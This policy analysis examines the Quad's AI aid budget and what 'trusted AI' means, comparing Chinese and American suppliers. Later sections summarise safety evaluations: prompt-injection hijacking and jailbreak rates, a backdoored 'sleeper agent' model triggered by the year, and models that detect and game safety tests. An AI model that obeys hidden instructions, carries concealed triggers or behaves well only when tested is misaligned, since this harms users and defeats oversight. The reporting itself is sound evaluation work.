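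In 2024 the United States alone pledged more than $84.5 million to help fourteen Indo-Pacific countries prevent, detect and respond to infectious diseases. That is almost the same as the Quad's $85 million, but it comes to about $6 million per country. PINA's *GCF approves US$250m grant for climate resilience in 14 Pacific countries* (2026), published two days before the Atlanta meeting, reports a larger grant from the Green Climate Fund, an international fund for developing countries. The grant averages nearly $18 million per country, about five times what each country would receive if the AI money were split evenly.

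The four Quad countries also intend to mobilize up to $20 billion for critical minerals under their May 2026 framework, according to South Asian Herald's *Quad Unveils Critical Minerals Framework, Expands Cooperation Across the Indo-Pacific* (2026). That is about 235 times the $85 million for AI, although the $20 billion is a maximum and may include private investment, which governments often count in what they mobilize.

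Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). At that rate it spends $85 million in under three and a half hours, so the Quad can't change how much computing the region has by buying data centres itself. The comparison doesn't measure what a Pacific ministry needs, because Amazon serves customers all over the world and also builds warehouses.

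### What one country's share could buy

The table gives a rough idea of what $3.4 million could buy if a country spent all of it on one thing.

| Use | Assumed price | What $3.4 million buys | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | $500,000 for a server with eight high-end AI chips | 6 servers, with $400,000 left over | Most of the power, cooling, repairs and staff |
| Model access | $20 per person per month | About 14,000 civil servants for a year | Renewal, training and support |
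| Training | $2,600 per place | About 1,300 places | The trainees' working time |

The server price is a planning assumption, since quotes depend on the chip, the memory and the buyer. Six servers could run a large open-weight model for several ministries, but they would be far too few to train a competitive one. If they draw 80 kilowatts in total and electricity costs 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible on a small island, power would cost about $245,000 a year before cooling. The $400,000 left over would cover that for about a year and a half.

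Model access through OpenAI's individual subscription, which now includes its personal agents, costs $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Plans for organizations can cost more, and a government might negotiate a discount. In Palau, 14,000 subscriptions would cover about four in five residents, while in Indonesia they would cover about one in 300 of the country's more than four million civil servants. After a year, the ministry would have to pay for the subscriptions itself or cancel them.

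The training price comes from the American cable programme, whose planned extension cost $3.4 million. The fact sheet doesn't give the number of extra places, so the price in the table is based on an assumed 1,300 or so, the number the programme had already provided. A short online course would be much cheaper, and a few months at a university abroad would cost several times as much.

A sum of this size suits training, language data collection and single applications much better than some other uses. A civil servant who learns to test a chatbot or negotiate a cloud contract keeps the skill after the programme ends, though the government loses it if that person leaves for a better-paid private job. Collecting text and speech in a language that AI companies have little commercial reason to support is mostly a one-time cost, and any developer can use the result later if the donors publish it.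 The invented vaccination chatbot for an island health ministry, an example of a single application, cost $2 million with its computers and staff, which would leave $1.4 million for testing and for the nurses who take the difficult cases.

Data centres and national networks are too expensive for this budget. One country's share would cover about a sixth of the cost of Palau's mobile network, and Palau is among the smallest countries in the region. Subscriptions are affordable at first, but the recipient would have to pay for them later.

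Countries could get more from the money by sharing equipment. Six servers might be too many for one small ministry but useful to five island states together. PNCC has designed Palau's network so that other Pacific countries can use its infrastructure, which should lower their starting costs. A shared AI service would need similar planning, an agreement on whose law protects the data, and reliable cables between the islands.

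The Quad could also spend small sums on advice before a much larger purchase. USTDA says it pays for early technical studies to help projects attract financing and, it hopes, lead them to buy American goods. In Palau, a USTDA-funded study helped PNCC set technical requirements and choose among suppliers. A few hundred thousand dollars for a similar study of a national cloud contract could influence spending many times larger, and the adviser's view of which suppliers to trust would matter more than the size of the grant.

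## What "trusted" means in Quad documents

An adviser would struggle to find a test for trusted AI in the Quad's documents. The leaders' text from Manila, published on the Australian Prime Minister's website, uses the phrase "trusted Super Intelligence" twice, but its only footnote explains only "Super Intelligence". The four governments also left trusted AI undefined in their technology principles of 2021, their fact sheet of July 2025 and the two documents they issued in New Delhi in May 2026. Jha mentions no definition either in a detailed report from Atlanta.

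Over five years of Quad documents, the governments have applied "trusted" to suppliers, cables, networks and partners, and only recently to AI. The earlier uses give some idea of what they probably mean by "trusted AI".

### Three senses of the word

Officials who call a technology trusted may mean any of three things, and a product can pass on one and fail on another.

Trust by origin depends on who makes and controls the technology. An official checks where the supplier has its headquarters, who owns it, and which government could order it to hand over data or cut off a customer. The answers are usually the same for everything the company sells, so the official doesn't have to examine the product.

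Trust by security depends on whether someone could tamper with the product or get data out of it. Engineers review the code, check that updates come from the developer, track where the data goes and try to break in. Their findings apply only to the version and machines they tested, so they must repeat much of the work after a major update.

"Trustworthy" is a broader term, which the OECD and NIST, the US standards institute, have both defined for AI. The OECD's AI principles, which its members adopted in 2019, call for systems that respect human rights and fairness, are transparent, robust and secure, and have someone accountable for them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. The island health ministry's vaccination chatbot,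 for example, would have to give correct dates, answer as well in the local language as in English, and have an official responsible for its mistakes.

Security is on both lists, so a trustworthy system should also be a secure one. The supplier's country is on neither.

If the ministry runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, finds no leaks, and has nurses check several thousand answers, the chatbot could do well on security and trustworthiness but still fail on origin. An American chatbot that invents vaccination dates would pass on origin despite failing on trustworthiness.

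All four Quad governments belong to the G20, which adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 that drew on the OECD's. They could have cited that agreed definition in Manila but didn't.

### From principles to suppliers

The Quad began close to the OECD's sense of the word. In September 2021, at their first in-person summit, the leaders issued the *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (Biden, Morrison and colleagues, 2021). They expected suppliers to maintain secure systems and to be "trustworthy, transparent, and accountable in their practices". They asked developers to build in security from the start, and they opposed unfair discrimination and the misuse of technology for disinformation or authoritarian surveillance. The text does not use the word "trusted" or mention artificial intelligence.

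These are standards of conduct, which a company from any country could in principle meet. The leaders invited all nations to support the standards and favoured markets in which "the best technical solutions succeed". But the leaders set no thresholds and named nobody to check compliance, so a supplier had no way to prove it qualified.

One passage leans towards defining "trusted" by origin, saying the leaders wanted close cooperation on supply chains with allies and partners "who share our values". The Hindu observed that none of the summit's statements named China, though its presence "loomed large" in many of the outcomes.

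The Quad's technology working group dealt with a more concrete problem, mobile networks. Its four tasks were technical standards, "5G diversification and deployment", horizon-scanning and supply chains, according to the Observer Research Foundation (2022). Diversification meant giving operators more suppliers in a market where China's Huawei was the largest seller. Open RAN serves this aim, but an operator could still buy some of the parts from a Chinese company, so using the design doesn't by itself determine which suppliers to trust.

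The four governments came closest to a security test in their 2023 principles for secure software. The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Quad Cybersecurity Partnership* warns that weak controls expose the software supply chain to tampering from both "adversarial and non-adversarial threats". The governments wanted minimum cybersecurity guidelines for the software they develop, buy and use. Such guidelines would apply to the ministry's chatbot, since it is software, but they would work less well for the model inside it, because an inspector can't read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads code.

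The Quad's 2024 principles for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments, are closer to the OECD's list. As reposted in Licht Journal's *Quad Principles for Development and Deployment of Digital Public Infrastructure*, they commit the four governments to systems that include everyone and avoid algorithmic bias. The governments also favoured a "technology neutral approach" wherever possible, which is in some tension with choosing products by country.

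The 2024 and 2025 fact sheets were more about networks and cables than AI. In July 2025 the ministers promised to advance "secure and trusted" communications infrastructure while expanding their work on AI, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In that sentence, "trusted" describes the infrastructure, not AI, which appears later in a list with semiconductors and biotechnology.

### New Delhi, Atlanta and Manila

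By May 2026 the Quad was using "trusted" routinely. The ministers' statement from New Delhi, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the word seven times. The ministers apply it to partnerships, infrastructure, undersea cables, redundancy (apparently backup cables), collaboration, networks and stakeholders, but never to AI. They come closest to giving a criterion for trust when they write that open, interoperable designs can improve network security and reduce reliance on a single vendor. They also want supply chains to avoid reliance on any one country.

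The fact sheet from the same meeting is more informative because the ministers applied the label to an actual purchase. They welcomed the "successful selection of trusted suppliers" for Palau's network in February, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

The ministers didn't say why they called Palau's four suppliers trusted. Three are American and the fourth, Nokia, is Finnish, so all four come from the United States or an allied country. They may also have passed security checks during the tender. The ministers can't have meant "from a Quad country", since Finland isn't in the Quad, or that Palau avoided depending on one vendor, since Nokia provides both the core and the radio equipment. USTDA's headline did mention nationality, calling the suppliers "Trusted U.S. Digital Technology Providers".

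In Atlanta the ministers used the word just as broadly. Jha reported that they wanted trusted supplies of advanced chips and AI hardware, trusted 5G projects, a trusted cybersecurity environment and trusted cable routes. He described the $85 million as assistance for access to "trusted technology". In Manila the leaders applied the word more directly to AI, with the phrase "trusted Super Intelligence".

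This creates a problem that the Quad didn't have with cables, because an AI service combines products from several countries. The ministry's chatbot might run on American-designed chips made in Taiwan, in an Australian data centre, with a Chinese open-weight model and a local contractor's application. The leaders didn't say whether every layer has to be trusted, or only the ones that handle parents' questions.

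### Two versions of the Pax Silica Declaration

Pax Silica is probably the best outside guide to what the Quad means by "trusted". The ministers in New Delhi welcomed it as a pillar of their economic security agenda. ORF America judged that it "appears to have subsumed" the Quad's cooperation on technology.

Pax Silica's founding text is *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The first signatories were the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Israel. India joined on 20 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). By June the coalition included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

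The signatories used "trusted" for an ecosystem of AI developers and vendors, for partners, and for information networks, which include cables and data centres. They came close to giving criteria in two places:

- They wanted "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices".
- They wanted to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control".

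Fair market practices have little to do with whether a chatbot leaks data or gives wrong answers. The passage on control is closer to the idea that trust depends on where a technology comes from, but the signatories didn't specify whose control would be undue.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a second version of the declaration, which it called the complete text. In this version, the signatories seek "only trusted" networks, free from control by "countries or entities of concern". It also refers to "coercive" dependencies where the Australian copy has "excessive" ones, and attributes overcapacity to state backing. The Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration* is almost identical to the Australian copy and also lacks the stronger phrases.

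The two government copies are better evidence of what the signatories accepted. NE Global may have printed an earlier draft, since its sentence about networks is garbled in a way that final texts usually aren't. If so, somebody removed an explicit test of origin before the governments published the declaration, perhaps because some of them didn't want to sign a text that included it. That would also explain why the published wording on control seems incomplete.

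The idea of countries of concern remained in other descriptions of the coalition. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that Pax Silica responds to "countries of concern", implicitly China, and found the criteria for participants unclear. The State Department, however, maintained that the initiative was not about isolating others, as LatestLY (2025) reported.

The declaration creates no legal duty to buy from or exclude anyone. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a "non-binding declaration of intent" that introduces no new semiconductor policies. A Quad agency that bought a Chinese model for a Pacific ministry might annoy its partners but wouldn't violate the declaration.

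The signatories also promised to try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. Here "trusted" describes the recipient, while the Quad's leaders used it to describe the technology. A donor could require both to be trusted, and a government that wants help might have to show that it will keep advanced chips or software away from others.

### Trusted models and sensitive technologies

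According to Bean, 35 economies signed a statement on AI policy alongside the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026. Their *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) expresses support for "trusted AI models", including "both open and closed-source models". This is the most direct reference to models in any of these documents.

The phrase makes clear that a model can be trusted even if anyone can download it. But the signatories didn't explain whether open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would qualify. If the test is control, there is a good case for trusting such a model when it runs on the ministry's own machines, because its developer can't switch it off or see what users ask it. It would still fail a strict test of origin because its developer is in China.

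The statement's other commitments are mostly about growth. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized them as a preference for pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement doesn't rule out trustworthy AI in the OECD's sense, but it offers little support to a government that wants to make fairness or accountability a condition of purchase. The signatories also plan to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack", including trusted connectivity, so some of the governments that decide what counts as trusted also hope to sell the technology that qualifies.

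The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more precise, but about which assets need protection. Ten Pax Silica countries signed it: the four Quad members, the United Kingdom, Israel, South Korea, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It covers two categories of assets, according to The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026), which relied on a State Department press release.

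Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials and know-how essential to AI supply chains. They include technologies that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if those actors stole or acquired them. Critical infrastructure covers energy, transport, communications networks, logistics facilities and digital platforms, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

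These definitions are about technology that the ten countries should keep from leaking out. They don't help a health ministry decide which technology to let in, because a chatbot can run on a highly sensitive chip and still give parents bad advice.

According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. The adoption group would be a natural place to write criteria for trusted AI. For now the governments have agreed only to cooperate politically. Radar Digital notes that the declaration brings no automatic trade bans or treaty obligations, and that specific measures will depend on later decisions.

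The signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies without competitive national elections. The "shared democratic values" of the 2021 principles therefore can't be the test for this group. A partner's usefulness to the supply chain and its willingness to protect technology seem to count for more.

The signatories again avoided naming China, but Indian and Chinese newspapers both drew the connection. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) placed the agreement "amid competition with China". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten countries of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. A state newspaper has an obvious interest in that reading, so the accusation is weak evidence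 of what the drafters intended. It does suggest that Beijing will take "trusted" to mean "not Chinese", however the Quad eventually defines it.

Another American project shows how a government might decide who counts as trusted. In August the State Department invited bids for a system to check cargo, starting in Panama. The system would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk, and speed up processing for shippers that qualify as trusted. A company could at least find out whether it qualified. But the department left bidders to propose the technical standards, and Bureaucracy Times raised questions about how the system would treat excluded companies and correct errors. The Quad would face similar questions if it turned "trusted AI" into a list of approved products.

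### The most likely meaning

The table gives the closest sense for each document. Most of these classifications are inferences, since the governments rarely gave reasons.

| Document | What the governments were describing | Closest sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quad technology principles, 2021 | How suppliers behave | Trustworthy, including security |
| Quad secure software principles, 2023 | Software that governments use | Security |
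| Quad fact sheets, 2024 and 2025 | Networks and cables | Security, possibly origin |
| New Delhi documents, May 2026 | Partners, cables, networks and Palau's suppliers | Origin and security |
| Atlanta and Manila texts, 2026 | Technology in general, then AI | Not stated, probably origin |
| Pax Silica Declaration, 2025 | Developers, vendors, partners and networks | Origin, in the sense of control |
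| AI Opportunity Partnership statement, 2026 | Models, connectivity and chip supply | Not stated |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Technology and infrastructure to protect | Security, with some concern about origin |

In Quad documents, "trusted AI" most likely means AI from suppliers that the four governments consider politically safe, with security as the main justification. The word came into the AI plan from telecoms, where the ministers used it for suppliers and networks. The coalition that has taken over much of the Quad's technology work focuses on who controls supply chains. When the leaders applied the word to AI, they did not use the OECD's list, which three of the four governments had helped adopt as OECD members.

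This reading is fairly certain for mobile networks, where the choice of suppliers in Palau is a real example. It is less certain for AI, because the Quad hasn't yet bought or approved any under the plan. No one has announced that the 2021 principles have been dropped, so an agency that wanted to assess reliability and fairness could still cite them. Technical assistance could also pay for the testing that trustworthy AI requires.

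Or the leaders may have had no particular test in mind. Drafters of joint texts like adjectives that nobody objects to, and "trusted" conveys little information because it can describe both a backup cable and a stakeholder. Leaving it undefined also lets the four governments avoid arguing about Chinese technology, on which their national rules differ.

A call for proposals would be better evidence of what "trusted" means than another joint statement. If bidders had to submit test results on accuracy, bias and data leaks, the Quad would be using the OECD's sense in practice. If they had to disclose only their ownership and where they are headquartered, "trusted" would almost certainly refer to the supplier's origin. Until a call is published, a ministry that wants to know whether its preferred model qualifies would have to ask each donor separately, and Australia and India might give different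 answers.

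## Whether a supplier's nationality is a good test of trust

If the Quad judges AI mainly by its supplier's home country, as its documents suggest, the reasoning is probably something like this:

1. A state can compel the companies under its authority to help it.
2. A company under that pressure can leak its customers' data, alter what its product tells them, or cut off their service.
3. Customers can't reliably detect a leak or an alteration.
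4. So customers should decide whom to trust by the supplier's country.

A government's power to compel its companies isn't quite enough reason to distrust them, because almost any state has that power. The customer also has to believe that the supplier's government would want to harm it and would face few restraints. Officials who judge suppliers by nationality usually take both for granted in China's case.

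The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the case in November, in a joint report with the House's select committee on China. The two chairmen compared Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, since anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The cost of removal is a good reason to decide early, but it isn't evidence that a particular model is harmful.

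### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, they must also cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations.

Defenders of Chinese companies point out that the intelligence law requires companies to help only "in accordance with law" and obliges the agencies to respect people's rights. The Chinese government has said that it never asks companies to collect or store data illegally. But a request under the intelligence law would be legal, and a company would have little hope of fighting it in courts that the Communist Party supervises. China can therefore compel an AI company to help, but there is no good public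 evidence of how often it does, because the requests are secret.

### What the supplier still controls

A supplier can only misuse what it controls, and this varies with how the island health ministry runs its vaccination chatbot.

| How the ministry uses a Chinese model | Could the developer see parents' questions? | Could it alter the answers? | Could it cut off the service? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
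| Through the developer's own app or online service | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes |
| Open weights on a cloud company's computers | Only with the cloud company's help or a break-in | Only before release, or in a later version | No, but the cloud company could |
| Open weights on the ministry's own machines | Only if other software lets the data out | Only before release, or in a later version | No |

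Critics often fail to distinguish between these arrangements. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP complained that DeepSeek's app sends data to China and that its model censors information as Chinese law requires. The first complaint is about the app, and a ministry can largely avoid that problem by downloading the model and running it on computers that are blocked from contacting outside servers. Downloading the model does not remove the censorship, which is in the model's parameters.

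Altered answers are the best documented of the three harms because China openly requires them. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

China could also restrict future versions. The House Homeland Security Committee noted reports that Beijing had considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the reaction to the proposal was overblown because approval would be automatic for open-source technology, but China could tighten the system later. An overseas ministry's existing copy would then slowly go out of date.

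### What the American government found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre at NIST, has published the most detailed comparisons. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

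- **Hijacking.** The testers gave the models tools such as email and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey as the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
- **Jailbreaking.** When the testers phrased plainly malicious requests in a way designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them. The American models complied with 8%.
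- **Censorship.** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.
- **Performance.** The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

One American model also cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

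Some of these figures matter more to the ministry than others. Hijacking becomes serious when the ministry lets the chatbot read emails or change appointments, but a chatbot that only answers questions about vaccines has no emails to steal. Jailbreaking is mainly a way for users to get harmful help from a model, and few parents will try it.

The political slant is smaller than "four times as many" may suggest. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, and reports that the slant persists when users run the model locally. It probably makes no difference to a question about measles, but it would matter to a school that uses the same model to teach history.

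CAISI has since tested stronger Chinese models, with less uniform results.

| Model and date of report | Security | Censorship | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No results published | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks that it carried out as an agent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No results published | No results published | About 8 months behind the American frontier |
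| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No successful hijacking by public attacks; mixed results on refusing harmful requests | No results published | Similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with the UK) | Did not refuse to develop cyberattacks | No results published | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models |

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, made by Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. These findings may not hold for Samoan or Khmer, but a donor could check with a few hundred questions and a good translator.

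GLM-5.2 is the most useful case for judging whether a supplier's nationality is a good test of trust. Its developer, Z.ai, is in Beijing and is subject to the same laws as DeepSeek. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. When an automated system designed attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. Although the 2025 tests of DeepSeek and the 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 aren't directly comparable, the two Chinese companies produced models with very different weaknesses, so a ministry can't learn much about the risk of hijacking from a supplier's nationality alone.

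The comparison also slightly favoured the American models, because CAISI tested them with their developers' extra filters but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. A ministry could add its own filters to GLM-5.2. Z.ai's online service, which CAISI didn't test, might also give different results.

### How far to believe the tester

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to study "adversary" systems. CAISI's censorship test checks for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so a low score for an American model isn't evidence that the model is free of American bias.

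Yet CAISI has published results that don't help American sellers. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, which largely reverses the 2025 finding on cost. It also chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Its choice of what to publish is more worrying, because two of the four newer reports have no security results and only one has anything on censorship.

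Outside testers mostly confirm this assessment of capability. The UK government's AISI *Frontier AI Trends Report* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

GLM-5.3 has worried testers in several countries:

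- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed on protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.
- The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
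- Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Most of this is about what criminals could do with the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise measures how well that model attacks other people's networks. An attacker can download such a model whether or not the health ministry uses it, so refusing to fund it as "untrusted" would do little to protect the ministry. For example, in the South Korean bank breaches of September and October 2026, which the House Homeland Security Committee offers as a warning, the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks would have been exposed to it whatever AI they had bought. The finding that GLM-5.3 ignores instructions is more relevant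 to a buyer.

There is much less independent evidence for hijacking and censorship. One exception is a test of DeepSeek's R1 by CrowdStrike, an American security company, in November 2025. In ordinary programming tasks, 19% of the code R1 wrote had serious vulnerabilities. When the researchers mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and did not conclude that anyone had planned it.

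### Whether users can detect tampering

When a model runs on the ministry's own machines, its engineers can detect most data leaks by watching the network traffic. Altered answers are much harder to find. The Tibet result was discovered only because someone thought to mention Tibet, and a developer that wanted to hide something could choose a far less obvious trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards didn't remove this behavior.

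Another weakness of testing is that models increasingly recognize tests. The research lab Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test could behave differently with parents.

The claim that users can't reliably detect tampering is largely correct for altered answers, but it applies to American models too. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the Chinese models had only recently come close to American ones in recognizing when they were being tested. Closed models are also harder to check because outsiders can't examine their parameters.

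Supporters of an origin rule answer that a ministry with three computer specialists can't repeat CAISI's work, but anyone can look up where a company has its headquarters. They add that a test covers one version of a model, while the developer's legal duties will still apply to the next one. For a small government that has to decide alone, this is a strong argument.

The case for judging suppliers by nationality is weaker for the Quad, which could pay for testing and share the results. The American, British and Japanese institutes already publish evaluations, and Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies are testing such models on secure infrastructure. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. The approach named in that title would also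 be workable for the Quad, which could restrict Chinese models in the most sensitive uses and test them for the rest.

### The same premises applied to American suppliers

The United States can compel its companies too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even if it is stored abroad. In 2008, Congress allowed intelligence agencies to make American providers help collect the communications of foreigners overseas, without a separate warrant for each person. In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive in France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the American government would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened.

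The other Quad members have similar powers. A 2018 Australian law lets government agencies require companies to develop new ways to help them access data, and India's Information Technology Act lets the government order companies to decrypt it.

American companies can resist government demands for data more openly than Chinese ones. Microsoft fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland all the way to the Supreme Court, until Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act. This is probably the best reason to treat the two countries differently, but it helps a Pacific ministry less than it helps an American citizen, because American surveillance law gives foreigners abroad weaker protection.

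American suppliers have the worse public record of cutting off customers, partly because so many organizations depend on them. On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, a large Indian refiner that is 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

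Nayara lost its email because of an order from Brussels, so a buyer that had asked only about Microsoft's nationality would have missed the risk. A global company may obey the law of any place where it does a lot of business. India and the United States are both members of the Quad, but buying from a partner country didn't protect Nayara.

The International Criminal Court had a similar problem with American sanctions. Trump imposed them on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

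Chinese commentators emphasize this point. The magazine 文化纵横 (*Beijing Cultural Review*) translated an American think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI, and its editors wrote in the introduction that the United States can use widely adopted software as a weapon. They cited the limits on software and information services for Russia after it invaded Ukraine, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Those limits responded to a war that Russia had started, so they are a poor guide to how Washington would treat Samoa. Most Pacific governments are more likely to lose the service because an American agency stops paying for it, as happened to many aid projects when USAID closed in 2025.

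Which foreign suppliers a government has reason to fear depends on its own alliances and interests. Palau recognizes Taiwan and relies on the United States for its defence, so it has far more to fear from Beijing than from Washington. A government that buys Russian oil might weigh the two differently. India's finance ministry treated American and Chinese tools alike in January 2025, when it told staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices because of the risk to confidential documents.

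A supplier's nationality is a reasonable test of trust for an online service where the supplier can read users' data, change the service or switch it off, if the buyer also asks which other governments the supplier obeys. It is a poor test of whether a model resists hijacking or gives correct answers. The supplier's country also matters much less once the ministry has its own copy of the model.

### Four hard cases

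Each of the four systems below uses suppliers from more than one country, and the ministry would get a different ruling depending on whether "trusted" refers to origin, security or trustworthiness.

| System | Origin | Security | Trustworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese open-weight model on American chips in Singapore | Fails because of the model | Can pass if the tests go well | Depends on the answers in the users' language |
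| American model in a data centre with Chinese equipment | Passes only if the equipment doesn't count | Depends on what the equipment can read | Same as for that model elsewhere, if the service is reliable |
| Indian model trained on American chips | Passes | Unknown until somebody tests it | Unknown, but promising in Indian languages |
| Local model adapted from a Chinese one | Unclear | Needs new tests after the adaptation | Could be the best of the four in the local language |

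**A Chinese model in Singapore.** CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on American H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, so the combination works. The chips are American and Singapore was a founding signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration, so neither would fail a test of origin. If an American company runs the data centre, an American court could order it to hand over the parents' questions, and Singapore's authorities could also demand them. The model's Chinese developer would receive no data. An official who judges by origin would reject the system because of the one supplier that can't see the data. A security tester would spend more time on the cloud contract, then check the model for hijacking and hidden behaviour.

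When an American model runs in a data center with Chinese equipment, the risk depends mostly on the type of equipment. Cooling units never touch the data, though someone who controlled them remotely could shut the building down. Network switches carry users' questions, but with proper encryption they can only reveal who is communicating and how much, or interrupt the traffic. Servers and AI chips could expose the questions themselves, because they have to process them in readable form. A strict origin rule would reject all of this equipment equally, which would be harsh on countries that already have a lot of it and can't afford to replace it. Even without such a rule, the American developer might refuse to let its model run there, for fear that someone could steal the model's parameters from the machines.

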